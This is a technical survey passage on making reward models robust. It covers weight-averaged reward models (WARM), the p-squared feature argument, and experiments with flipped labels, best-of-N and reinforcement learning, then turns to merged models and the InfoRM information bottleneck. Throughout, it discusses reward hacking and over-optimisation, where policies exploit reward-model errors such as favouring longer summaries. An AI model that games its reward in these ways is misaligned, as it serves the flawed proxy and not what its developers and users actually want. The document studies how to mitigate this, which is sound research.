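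A model with one parameter, φ, and the score r = φ² shows the difference between averaging scores and averaging weights. Two models with parameters of 1.0 and 1.2 give scores of 1.00 and 1.44, which average 1.22, while a model with the averaged parameter, 1.1, gives 1.21. Moving the parameters closer together, to 1.05 and 1.15, halves the difference between the two models' scores, from 0.44 to 0.22, but cuts the gap between the mean score and the averaged model's score to a quarter, from 0.01 to 0.0025.

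*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) uses similar reasoning to explain linear mode connectivity. Once a network's gradients stop changing during training, its outputs depend almost linearly on further changes to the parameters, so the weight-averaged model and the ensemble give nearly the same outputs.

Real reward models are not infinitesimally close, so Ramé and colleagues tested the approximation on 92,000 pairs of summaries from outside the training distribution. Several policies had written these summaries, some only pretrained and others trained further with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The researchers took two reward models and moved λ from 0 to 1, measuring the accuracy of the interpolated weights and of the interpolated scores at each point. They repeated this for four kinds of pair:

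- two checkpoints from one run, at 8,000 and 10,000 steps
- two runs that differed only in data order
- two runs with different learning rates
- two runs from different SFT checkpoints (Baklava)

The accuracy curves for averaged weights and averaged scores matched closely. Both rose above the straight line between the two models' own accuracies, particularly when the models were more diverse. The gains were small, with all accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaged weights were also slightly more accurate than averaged scores, which a first-order argument cannot explain. The test measured accuracy on a fixed set of summaries, so it does not show whether the two methods would agree as closely on the unusual responses that a policy finds through optimisation.

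*Merge and Guide* (2025) found a similar result for value models, which predict the eventual reward of a response while the policy is still writing it. Merging the models' weights steered the policy about as well as combining their separate predictions.

### What it costs

WARM needs M training runs, the same number as an ensemble of M fine-tuned reward models. The runs can proceed in parallel without exchanging data, and a developer who already trains several models to find good settings can average them instead of discarding all but one. WARM saves computation and memory later, when the policy's outputs are scored. Ramé and colleagues used reward models of 1 billion parameters and a policy of 8 billion. Their best policy trained for 3,500 steps on batches of 128 summaries, a total of 448,000. Scoring these with six separate reward models would take about 2.7 million passes and hold 6 billion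 parameters in memory, while the average of the six needs 448,000 passes and 1 billion parameters.

This saving means losing the individual scores, so a developer cannot take their minimum or penalise disagreement among them, as WCO and UWO do. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the plain mean often does about as well as more complex rules. This holds less well for small reward models trained on noisy labels, as in Coste and colleagues' tests.

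Fu and Xue's merged reward model also avoids the M separate training runs, because its sub-networks train together inside one model. One sub-network is shared across all inputs and has a fixed weight in the average. A short calibration step sets the weights of the other sub-networks while all remaining parameters stay frozen.

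## Why averaging weights differs from averaging scores

By the first-order argument, averaging weights and averaging scores should give nearly the same result. But averaged weights did slightly better in the tests on unfamiliar summaries, and Ramé and colleagues point to a more consistent advantage in earlier work on images. Their explanation is that averaging weights suppresses features that models learn in only a few training runs, including the accidental details that allow a reward model to memorise wrong labels.

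### Features that some runs learn and others miss

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) developed the model of learning behind this explanation in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. Their model distinguishes spurious features from invariant ones, which predict the right answer everywhere.

Their example is a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. An animal's shape is an invariant feature, while its background and fur are spurious. Suppose one network has learned shape and background, another has learned shape and fur, and both are given an image of a brown-furred dog on grass. In the training images, grass appeared with cows and brown fur with camels. The first network gives dog 0.4, cow 0.6 and camel 0, and the second gives dog 0.4, cow 0 and camel 0.6. Both are wrong, but averaging their scores gives dog 0.4, cow 0.3 and camel 0.3, which is right. Averaging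 halves the cow and camel scores because each comes from a spurious feature that only one network learned, and it leaves the dog score unchanged because both networks learned shape.

This benefit does not depend on whether the developer averages weights or scores. In Lin and colleagues' model, the two methods give identical predictions when the networks have no features in common. They differ only in how much extra emphasis they give to features that several networks share.

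### From p to p squared

Suppose a two-layer reward model has, for each feature it has learned, a detector in the lower layer and an output weight in the upper layer that sets how much the feature counts toward the score. For a given feature, let fᵢ be 1 if run i learned it and 0 if not. Each run has both the detector and the output weight or neither, so the feature adds fᵢ × fᵢ × s to run i's score, where s is the feature's strength in the response.

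Let p be the probability that a run learns the feature. As the number of runs M grows, the feature's contribution approaches:

- Averaged scores: mean of (fᵢ × fᵢ) × s → p × s
- Averaged weights: (mean of fᵢ) × (mean of fᵢ) × s → p² × s

The first line follows because fᵢ is either 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing. In the second, averaging weakens the detector and the output weight separately, and the model then multiplies them. If half the runs learn a feature, the averaged detector and output weight are each at half strength, so together they produce a quarter of the original effect.

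Suppose 90% of runs learn that a good summary covers the main point of a post, and 20% learn some accidental detail. Averaging scores gives the two features coefficients of 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5. Averaging weights gives 0.81 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20.

These are limits for a very large number of runs, but the coefficient for any M is easy to derive. Multiplying the averaged detector by the averaged output weight produces M² products, each combining one run's detector with one run's output weight. In M of these products both parts come from the same run, so the product is 1 with probability p. In the other M(M − 1) they come from different runs, and both runs must have learned the feature, which has probability p². Dividing the total by M² gives the expected coefficient:

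p/M + p²(M − 1)/M

| Models averaged | Coefficient for p = 0.9 | Coefficient for p = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.120 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.067 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.056 | 14.6 |
| No limit | 0.810 | 0.040 | 20.3 |

Averaging scores leaves the expected coefficients at 0.9 and 0.2, however many models are used. Averaging the weights of just six models cuts the rarer feature's coefficient to a third of its original value and barely changes the common one's. The effect is strongest for a feature that only one run in six has learned, which keeps 1/6 of its strength when scores are averaged and 1/36 when weights are averaged.

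### What the derivation assumes

The result depends on several simplifications:

- Features are orthogonal, so a detector for one never responds to another.
- Each response is a collection of these features with very little noise.
- A run learns a feature completely or not at all.
- Training data are unlimited, so the upper layer fits the detected features perfectly.
- The runs are independent, and each has the same chance of learning a given feature.
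- The network has two layers.

The derivation assumes unlimited data, which is awkward for a theory of memorisation because a network can memorise only a limited set of examples. Ramé and colleagues treat memorised details as features with a low p, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the derivation. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because WARM's runs share their pretraining, initial scoring layer and preference data, so they probably learn many of the same features.

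The assumption that features are all or nothing also ignores differences in how strongly networks use them. Lin and colleagues show that if one network is much more confident than another, it dominates the average and much of the benefit of averaging disappears. They found this when averaging a pretrained image model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Training the fine-tuned version with methods that reduce overconfidence raised the averaged model's accuracy on five shifted test sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. WARM's learning rates vary up to tenfold between runs, so its reward models may also differ in how strongly they use a feature.

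Ramé and colleagues suggest that similar assumptions at each layer of a network with L layers would give a coefficient of p to the power L. With three layers, the ratio in the example would rise to about 91. But the formula cannot hold literally for a large language model. With 30 layers, even a feature that 90% of runs learn would keep only about 4% of its strength, so the averaged model would hardly respond to anything. WARM's reward models do not behave this way, since averaging slightly improves their accuracy.

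Lin and colleagues' own analysis suggests why the effect is milder in practice. Fine-tuning starts from a working network and changes both layers slightly. The resulting score has three parts:

1. a fixed part from the original network
2. a linear part, from the change to one layer acting on the original weights of the other
3. a bilinear part, from the two changes multiplied together

The fixed and linear parts are the same whether we average weights or scores. Only the bilinear part differs, and it is small when the changes are small.

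Suppose a network has one detector, a, and one output weight, b, and its score is a × b. If both start at 1 and one of two runs raises both to 1.1, the runs' scores are 1.21 and 1.00. Averaging the scores gives 1.105, while averaging the weights gives 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025, which loses about 2% of the gain. If both had started at 0 and one run had raised them to 1, averaging scores would give 0.5 and averaging weights 0.25, a loss of half. The full p² penalty therefore applies to features that the starting model lacks, while a feature that fine-tuning merely strengthens scores almost the same under both methods.

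*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* uses constant gradients to explain why averaging weights works. But if the gradients were exactly constant, the bilinear part would vanish, and averaging weights would have no advantage over averaging scores. WARM therefore needs reward models that are close enough to linear for their weights to be averaged, but nonlinear enough for the result to differ from averaging their scores.

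### When most runs learn the wrong thing

The formula favours common features, good or bad. Suppose 95% of runs learn that longer summaries are better, because length is easy to detect and preferred summaries in the training data tend to be longer, while only 40% learn to check a summary's accuracy. Averaging scores gives length 2.4 times the weight of accuracy. Averaging the weights of many models gives coefficients of 0.90 and 0.16, a ratio of 5.6. With six models, the ratio is about 4.6.

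The difference could change which summary wins. Suppose one summary is ahead by one unit on length and another by three units on accuracy. With averaged scores, the accurate summary wins by 1.20 to 0.95. With averaged weights, the long one wins by 0.90 to 0.48. This is an inference from the formula, and Ramé and colleagues do not report such a case. They acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on length, WARM will probably do the same. The formula also implies that WARM could rely on length more heavily than an ensemble of the same models would.

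Whether averaging weights helps therefore depends on what the runs have in common. Lin and colleagues simulated this with pairs of models under a severe distribution shift. When the models shared no features, averaging weights and averaging scores both reached 97.4% accuracy, while either model alone reached 86.6%. In another case, each model had learned 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and the two shared 4 invariant features but only 1 spurious feature. Averaging weights then reached 99.9%, and averaging scores reached 98.9%.

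Lin and colleagues conjecture that real networks resemble the second case. Spurious features are numerous, so two runs will seldom learn the same ones, whereas invariant features are few and most runs learn them. The conjecture seems less likely to hold for preference data, where a few spurious features such as length are easy for every run to learn, as the hacks that succeeded against whole ensembles showed.

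Ramé and colleagues connect their result to research on invariance, the search for features that keep predicting the label across data sources. In WARM, however, all runs use the same preference data, so a feature that appears in every run may reflect a habit of the labellers. They propose an extension that averages reward models trained on data from different groups of labellers, which would make a habit peculiar to one group less common across the runs. By the same formula, this would also discount legitimate minority preferences. A preference held by one group in five would get 1/25 of its full weight instead of 1/5.

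### The test with flipped labels

Ramé and colleagues tested their explanation by swapping 25% of the training labels and training pairs of reward models on the altered data. A swapped label usually contradicts the general patterns in the data, so a model can fit it only by using details specific to that comparison. If different runs use different details, averaging their weights should remove much of what they memorised.

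They then compared averaged weights with averaged scores on four sets of comparisons. For one pair of reward models trained with identical settings, the results were:

| Comparisons | Range of accuracies plotted | Averaged weights relative to averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, swapped labels | 45–49% | Much lower |
| Training data, correct labels | 89.4–90.2% | Slightly lower |
| New comparisons like the training data | 76.6–77.8% | Similar or slightly higher |
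| Summaries from a different distribution | 70.8–71.6% | Higher |

The ranges cover the individual reward models and both kinds of average. On the swapped labels, accuracy means agreement with the wrong answer, so lower is better. Averaged weights reproduced fewer wrong labels than averaged scores, and fewer than the individual models' accuracies would predict. Other pairs showed the same ordering. Across all pairs and all four sets, the accuracy of averaged weights ranged from about six percentage points below that of averaged scores to two points above.

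Reduced memorisation is the clearest result, but much memorisation remains. A reward model that is correct on about 77% of new comparisons should match about 23% of swapped labels if it has memorised none of them. Even the weight-averaged model matched roughly 45%.

The gain on unfamiliar summaries is much smaller. For the pair in the table, the whole plotted range is less than one percentage point, so the advantage of averaged weights over averaged scores must be even smaller, although Ramé and colleagues call averaged weights "far better" on these summaries. A small gain in accuracy could matter more when a policy is trained against the reward model, because training can exploit the model's mistakes, but this experiment did not involve a policy.

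The pattern also has other possible explanations. Averaged weights also fitted the correct training labels slightly less well, as expected of any method that makes a model follow its training data less closely. Ramé and colleagues did not identify individual features or count how many runs had learned them, so the experiment supports the idea that averaging reduces memorisation but does not establish that p² is the reason.

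They also argue that a reward model that memorises fewer details should give smoother scores, meaning that a small change in a response changes its score only slightly. Sudden jumps make a reward hard for a policy to learn from and give it more errors to exploit. This is a reason to expect steadier reinforcement learning with WARM, but they did not measure smoothness.

### Evidence from other models

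In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested whether averaging weights removes what only one model has learned. They fine-tuned copies of BERT, a Google language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In part of the training data, they inserted special tokens that revealed the label through a simple rule, such as which of two tokens came first. Each copy learned one such shortcut, with over 95% accuracy on reviews where it applied.

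Averaging the weights of two models with different shortcuts produced a model that still judged ordinary reviews well but had lost both shortcuts. Averaging six models reduced accuracy on the shortcuts to about chance and slightly improved it on ordinary reviews. A single model trained on all the data together lost far fewer of the shortcuts. But when two models had learned the same shortcut, their average kept it with only a small drop in accuracy.

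These results fit the theory, since averaging removed behaviours that only one model had and preserved those that both had. They do not distinguish p² from p, because Zaman and colleagues compared the averaged model with individual models and with joint training, not with averaged scores. Their models also learned different shortcuts because they were trained on different data, whereas WARM's runs all train on the same preferences.

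Lin and colleagues compared averaging weights with averaging scores, using the image model CLIP and a version of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaging weights did better on shifted versions of ImageNet, where both models should have useful features in common. It did no better than averaging scores on images of scenes, cars, textures and food, for which the fine-tuned model had learned little that was relevant. The results match the theory, but Lin and colleagues inferred the overlap in features from how the models were trained and did not measure it.

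Measurements inside fine-tuned networks suggest that the p² effect is weak. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied image and text models that shared a pretrained starting point, comparing the internal features of a weight-averaged model with the average of the original models' features. In the layers they examined, the two had nearly the same direction and length. A strong p² effect would have made the averaged model's features noticeably shorter, at least where the original models differed. However, the measurements cover each layer's features as a whole, so rare features could shrink considerably with little effect on the results.

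*Vanishing Feature* (2024) reports that merging image classifiers weakened the input-dependent part of the signal so much that the output became largely independent of the image. This resembles the p-to-the-power-L prediction and shows that, when the effect is too strong, a merged network can lose useful features along with accidental ones. WARM probably avoids this because its fine-tuned models stay close to their common starting point.

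A more recent result goes against the theory, which predicts that a skill only one model has should survive better when outputs are averaged than when weights are. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested ways to combine several specialised versions of a small model that chooses between options. Averaging weights kept 52% of the specialists' gains, while averaging output probabilities kept 26%. Geometric averaging of the probabilities, which is closer to averaging scores, kept at most 36%. The result does not directly refute the account of WARM, because these were not reward models and each specialist had extra training data of its own. But it does show that p² is an unreliable guide to what survives when the models differ more than WARM's do.

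## Tests of weight-averaged reward models under optimisation

Besides measuring accuracy on fixed sets of summaries, Ramé and colleagues tested WARM under optimisation, with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning.

### Two measures of quality

The tested reward models were 1-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM. Ramé and colleagues used two larger PaLM models to measure quality independently of the score being optimised.

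A control reward model had the same architecture as the 8-billion-parameter policy and was pretrained separately from the small reward models. It agreed with the labels on 80.1% of the 92,000 unfamiliar comparisons, compared with about 76% for the small reward models. Its output, the control score, has the same role as the gold score in Gao and colleagues' simulation.

The other judge was the model that had labelled the training data. It has 340 billion parameters, according to Ramé and colleagues' slides. It compared two summaries of the same post, writing out its reasoning before choosing one, and its choices were used to calculate a win rate. It judged each pair in both orders to guard against a preference for whichever summary came first.

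### Best-of-N

An SFT PaLM model generated 8 candidate summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and an SFT T5 model generated 1,000 for each of 1,000 posts. Ramé and colleagues ran the tests with clean training labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped.

The average of six reward models (M = 6) did best in all four settings. These approximate figures come from the published plots:

| Candidates | Training labels | Highest control score | Largest lead over the best single reward model |
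|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, N = 8 | Clean | 5.75 | 0.14 |
| PaLM, N = 8 | 25% flipped | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| T5, N = 1000 | Clean | 7.0 | 0.35 |
| T5, N = 1000 | 25% flipped | 6.5 | 0.6 |

The leads from weight averaging were small compared with the gains from best-of-N itself. With T5 candidates and clean labels, going from one random summary to the best of 1,000 raised the control score by about four points, and averaging six models accounted for about a third of a point. The leads were larger with noisy labels, as expected if averaging reduces memorisation of wrong labels. Averaging the weights of two models also beat averaging their scores.

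The labeller preferred WARM's choice to a random T5 summary in up to 92.5% of cases. Single reward models also beat random choice easily, so direct comparisons between methods are more informative. The other methods' choices beat those of the six-model average about 38% to 50% of the time with clean labels, and about 30% to 50% with noisy ones.

Accuracy again did not reliably identify the best single reward model. With clean labels, the model that was most accurate on unfamiliar comparisons chose worse T5 summaries than the second most accurate one.

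Ramé and colleagues also tried a set-up closer to Gao and colleagues' simulation, in which the control model supplied the training labels. WARM still did better, but by at most about 0.13 points. The researchers noticed that these labels changed how much the reward models differed from one another, and they preferred the other set-up because they considered it more realistic.

With WARM, quality kept improving up to N = 1000. The best-of-N results therefore show that the averaged model chooses better summaries, but they provide little evidence of how well it resists over-optimisation.

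### Reinforcement learning

Ramé and colleagues trained the policy with a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. REINFORCE makes a summary more likely if the summary's reward exceeds a baseline, which a second model predicts. They set the KL penalty coefficient, β, to 0.003 for clean labels and 0.01 for noisy ones.

This time over-optimisation was obvious. The control score rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the SFT model. Averaging the weights of more reward models raised the control score and kept it high for longer. A policy trained on the mean score of two reward models over-optimised early, and its control score stayed well below that of a policy trained with a single reward model made by averaging the same two models' weights.

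That gap is surprising, since the two methods had been almost equally accurate on fixed summaries. The p² argument may explain it, because reinforcement learning may exploit exactly the features that only one run has learned. The gap could also be due to chance, because reinforcement learning runs vary and Ramé and colleagues do not report repeating theirs.

After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with the six-model average beat the SFT model in 99.8% of the labeller's comparisons. But according to the slides, ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward model already won 98.5%, so this comparison leaves almost no room for WARM to show an advantage. The WARM policy also won 79.4% of direct comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model, which is a more useful result. None of the other policies beat the WARM policy at any point between steps 2,000 and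 6,000.

The size of WARM's advantage depends on when training stops and on the KL penalty. When Ramé and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy after equal numbers of steps, WARM's win rate ranged from roughly 20% to 80%. They had picked step 3,500 for the main comparison because the control score was best there.

### Interaction with the KL penalty

For a policy 200 nats away from the SFT model, the KL penalty averages 0.2 points at β = 0.001, 0.6 points at β = 0.003 and 2 points at β = 0.01. Ramé and colleagues tried all three values with clean labels. The approximate extremes across all the policies they plotted were:

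| β | Highest control score | Lowest control score | Largest KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | −7.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.003 | 11 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 700 |

The runs at β = 0.01 lasted about 17,500 steps, roughly twice as long as the others, so a strong penalty slowed the decline but did not rule it out.

The averaged reward model stays reliable further from the SFT model, so it worked best with a lower penalty coefficient β than a single reward model, and its best policies moved further from the SFT model. Coste and colleagues' ensembles also needed a much smaller penalty than single reward models.

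A developer who switches to WARM but keeps a penalty β tuned for a single reward model may therefore miss part of the benefit. This also complicates experiments, because a given β may suit one method better than another. Ramé and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing WARM with a single reward model at all three values of β, and WARM gave better combinations of control score and KL overall.

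Averaging did not make up for all the damage from noisy labels. At β = 0.01, the best control score was about 10 with clean labels and about 7 with a quarter of the labels flipped, though WARM did better than the alternatives in both cases.

### Why WARM delays the collapse

WARM delays over-optimisation but does not prevent it. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not improve the best policy. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the four extra models, which were the least accurate of the ten, prevented any improvement.

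Diminishing returns would also produce this pattern. Averaging six models would remove five-sixths of the error variance unique to individual training runs, and adding four more would remove only another fifteenth of the original variance. Errors common to all the runs would remain, and a policy trained for long enough could still exploit them.

A delay is still useful because it gives developers more time to stop training while the policy is good. But they can't tell when to stop from the proxy score, so they need another measure. Ramé and colleagues used the control model. Other developers could have human raters or a larger reward model score occasional samples, which takes much less labour or compute than scoring every training response that way.

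### Limits of the comparison

Ramé and colleagues limited their ensembles to two members to save computation, while WARM averaged up to ten models. The two-model comparison is fair and favours WARM, but it doesn't show whether a six-member ensemble would match the six-model weight average, and Coste and colleagues had found noticeable gains up to the fourth member. Ramé and colleagues also combined the ensemble members' scores only by taking the mean, and the members shared their pretraining. So they didn't test the cautious rules that helped most with weak reward models, or the separately pretrained ensembles that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

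A single larger reward model would have been another useful baseline, because training six models of 1 billion parameters takes roughly as much computation as training one of 6 billion on the same data. Averaging raised accuracy on unfamiliar summaries by about a percentage point, to just under 77%, whereas the 8-billion-parameter control model reached 80.1%. Differences in pretraining may explain part of that gap. WARM would still have an advantage during policy training, because a larger model takes more computation to score each response.

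Another problem is that the model that decided the win rates had also labelled the training data, so the evaluation treated its quirks as signs of quality. If it liked long summaries too much, a policy that wrote ever longer ones would have appeared to improve. The control model offers only limited protection, because its 80.1% accuracy also measures agreement with that labeller. Using the same model to label and judge doesn't obviously favour WARM over a single reward model, since both learned from the same labels, but it could hide errors that both share.

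No people rated the summaries. Ramé and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that the labelling method agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. That agreement may not hold for the unusual text a policy produces after thousands of optimisation steps. All the experiments used one task, summarising Reddit posts, so they do not show how WARM performs on long answers or conversations.

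### Other merged models

Fu and Xue's merged reward model, UMM-RM, first released in December 2025, starts with eight copies of each feed-forward layer of the SFT model (a layer that processes each token separately). These copies are its "experts". Each token passes through the shared expert and through two, four or six of the other seven, which a small trained network called a router selects. After training on preferences, the method merges the experts in each layer:

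Θ_merged = α·Θ₀ + g₁·Θ₁ + … + g₇·Θ₇

Here Θ₀ contains the shared expert's parameters, and α is its fixed weight, normally 0.75. The other weights add up to 0.25. They start equal, at about 0.036 each, and the calibration step adjusts them using 1,000 preference pairs.

With these starting weights, the merge does less averaging than the number of experts suggests. If the experts' errors were independent and equally large, the merged model would keep 57% of one expert's error variance, compared with 50% for a plain average of two models and 12.5% for a plain average of eight. Any advantage over WARM therefore probably comes more from how the experts train together than from the averaging.

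Fu and Xue compared UMM-RM with a stand-in for WARM, an average of three reward models trained at different learning rates. All were built on TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, UMM-RM with four or six routed experts generally led to higher gold scores than the average did. The comparison may understate WARM's performance, because it used only three models and Fu and Xue do not mention linear probing. The 13-billion-parameter gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies.

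UMM-RM did not eliminate over-optimisation either. Its gold scores fell after their peak, though they ended well above those of a standard reward model. With six routed experts, the merged model's gold score reached a higher peak and then declined, while the unmerged version's generally kept rising. The result also depended on α. When α was 0.1, the proxy score climbed late in training while the gold score fell.

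The merged model scored responses as fast as a standard reward model, while the unmerged version took 2.4 times as long and a four-member ensemble took four times as long. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with one hour for a standard model and four for the ensemble.

Fu and Xue also had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compare the policies' answers. The table gives the results for the policy trained with the six-expert version:

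| Opponent | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a standard reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| SFT model | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Policy trained with a mean ensemble | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Policy trained with a WCO ensemble | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Policy trained with a UWO ensemble | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The narrow margin over the SFT model suggests that training improved the answers only slightly. The four-expert version won 11.8% of its comparisons with the mean ensemble and lost 17.1%. Fu and Xue report no such comparison with WARM.

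Merging can also add specialist knowledge to a reward model. *DogeRM* (2024) averages the weights of a reward model with those of a language model fine-tuned in a specialist field, both built from the same pretrained model. It keeps the reward model's scoring layer, since the language model has none. The merge is meant to improve how the reward model scores specialist answers, which could remove errors caused by missing knowledge. But WARM's argument about features that only some runs learn does not apply, because DogeRM does not average several reward models trained independently on the same preferences.

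Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, combined the weights of policies instead, after reinforcement learning had finished. They trained one policy to write programs that passed every test and another whose reward ignored the larger tests, so that slow programs could still earn full marks. They then combined the two:

θ = (1 − λ)·θ_loose + λ·θ_strict

Values of λ between 0 and 1 give a weighted average of the two policies. A value of 2 gives 2θ_strict − θ_loose, which moves past the strict policy, away from the loose one. On problems that both the λ = 2 model and the strict policy solved, the λ = 2 model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. On hard problems, increasing λ reduced failures from exceeding time or memory limits but increased wrong answers and crashes, so the share of problems solved stayed nearly constant over a wide range of λ. Unlike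 WARM, the method also requires developers to know which hack they want to suppress, because they must design a reward that encourages it.

### Use in released models

Developers have used weight averaging in released models but have published little about its effect. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes averaging models from experiments with different data or training settings at several stages, including reward modelling. This resembles WARM, but Meta's description cites earlier work on weight averaging instead.

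Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it used "improved versions" of WARM and two related methods, BOND and WARP, in the reinforcement learning stage of Gemma 3, a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. BOND trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling, and WARP averages the weights of policies. Google DeepMind trained the weight-averaged reward models on human feedback, unlike those in the original WARM experiments.

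The report does not explain the improvements or say how many reward models went into each average. Its experiments on individual design choices concern other parts of the system, such as the architecture and image processing. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on blind human comparisons, against 1220 for its predecessor. But Google DeepMind had changed much of the training at once, so WARM's contribution to the gain is unknown. The developers did consider WARM practical at that scale, since they used it in Gemma 3.

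According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google trained its translation models against several reward models at once. Most were specialised measures of translation quality, and one was a general reward model adapted from the Gemma 3 training set-up. It may therefore have inherited weight averaging, but the report describes only its origin and range of tasks.

Google DeepMind's 2026 report on Gemma 4 describes similar post-training, with an added mode for reasoning before answering, but does not name or cite WARM. Six of WARM's seven inventors are among Gemma 4's core contributors, which makes continued use of the method plausible but does not confirm it.

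## Reward models with an information bottleneck

WARM trains several reward models and keeps mainly what they have in common. InfoRM trains one and limits how much information about a response can affect its score. Miao and colleagues argue that this limit makes the reward model keep what predicts human preference and drop incidental details that a policy could exploit.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables A and B, it is the average of a log ratio:

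I(A; B) = average of log( p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) )

Here p(a, b) is the probability that the two values occur together. If A and B are independent, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. The unit is the nat, as for KL divergence.

A preference label has two possible values. If both are equally likely, the label's uncertainty is log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the most information the responses can carry about it. Suppose exactly one response in every pair uses bullet points. If labellers prefer the bulleted response half the time, the bullets carry no information about the label. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the bullets carry 0.02 nats, rising to 0.13 at 75% and 0.37 at 90%.

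Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 2000. It compresses an input X into a representation S that still predicts a target Y, by minimising I(X; S) − λ I(S; Y). A larger λ favours prediction over compression. Neither mutual information term can be computed exactly for text, because that would require the probabilities of all possible texts. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alexander Alemi and colleagues replaced both terms with bounds that a neural network can optimise. Miao and colleagues adapted this version to preference comparisons.

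### From the objective to the loss

Let X be a prompt with its two responses, Y the label, and S the latent representation that the reward model computes from X. InfoRM's objective is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

I(S; Y) is what the representation reveals about the label. I(X; S | Y) is what it reveals about the responses beyond anything the label already tells us, and β sets the price of this extra information. (This β is separate from the one in the KL penalty.)

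Miao and colleagues then replace I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S), which is all the information that the representation holds about the responses. The model computes S without seeing the label, so the two quantities are related by

I(X; S | Y) = I(X; S) − I(S; Y)

The replacement therefore also charges for information about the label. Substituting this identity into the original objective shows how much changes:

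- Original: (1 + β) I(S; Y) − β I(X; S)
- Simplified: I(S; Y) − β I(X; S)

The two objectives differ by β I(S; Y), which is at most 0.069 nats per pair when β = 0.1. The best representation depends only on the ratio of the two coefficients, so the simplified objective with β = 0.1 has the same optimum as the original with β = 0.111. The simplification matters more when β is large. Once β reaches 1, keeping information cannot improve the simplified objective, while the original still favours a representation that holds only what predicts the label.

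The identity also shows that the original objective is equivalent to a trade-off between information about the label and total information. The objective therefore has no separate test of relevance, although it appears to penalise only irrelevant information.

Two bounds turn the simplified objective into a loss. The first is a lower bound on I(S; Y), equal to the average log-probability the model assigns to the actual label plus a constant. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, maximising this bound is the same as minimising the usual preference loss. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that ordinary reward-model training therefore already maximises a bound on mutual information. InfoRM adds a penalty on the information that the representation S retains about the input.

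The second is an upper bound on I(X; S). This quantity equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of S for one input and the distribution of S over all inputs. The overall distribution is unknown, so InfoRM uses a standard normal distribution (mean 0, spread 1 in every dimension) in its place. Any substitute can only raise the average divergence, so the result is never too low. For each pair, the loss becomes

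loss = −log σ( g(s⁺) − g(s⁻) ) + β ( KL⁺ + KL⁻ )

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the latent representations of the preferred and rejected responses, g turns a representation into a score, and KL⁺ and KL⁻ are the two responses' divergences from the standard normal distribution.

### How the model computes a score

A language model first reads the prompt and one response. A new linear layer converts its final internal state into two numbers for each latent dimension, a mean μ and a spread σ. The model then draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and computes

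s = μ + σ × ε

Writing the random draw this way lets training adjust μ and σ by gradient descent. A small network then converts s into a score.

The bottleneck usually has 128 latent dimensions, so the new layer has 256 outputs. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, whose internal state has 4,096 numbers, the layer adds only about a million parameters. InfoRM therefore takes almost the same compute to run as a standard reward model.

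The noise limits the information passed on more than the small number of dimensions does. Without noise, a single number with enough decimal places could encode an entire response. But if the noise has a spread of 0.5, the scoring network cannot reliably distinguish two means that are 0.1 apart.

For one dimension, the KL divergence from the standard normal distribution is

KL = ½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ² )

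| Mean | Spread | KL (nats) | Charge at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | 0.231 |

A dimension with mean 0 and spread 1 for every response carries no information and adds nothing to the penalty. Moving the mean away from 0 or reducing the spread makes the dimension more informative but increases the penalty. Training keeps a dimension in use only if it lowers the preference loss by more than it increases the penalty.

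Suppose a dimension records whether a response uses bullet points, with a mean of 1 for the bulleted response, −1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. At β = 0.1, the two penalties total 0.164 per pair. If labellers prefer the bulleted response 75% of the time, this information can lower the average preference loss by at most 0.131, which is less than the penalty. At 80%, the maximum reduction rises to 0.193, and the dimension is worth keeping.

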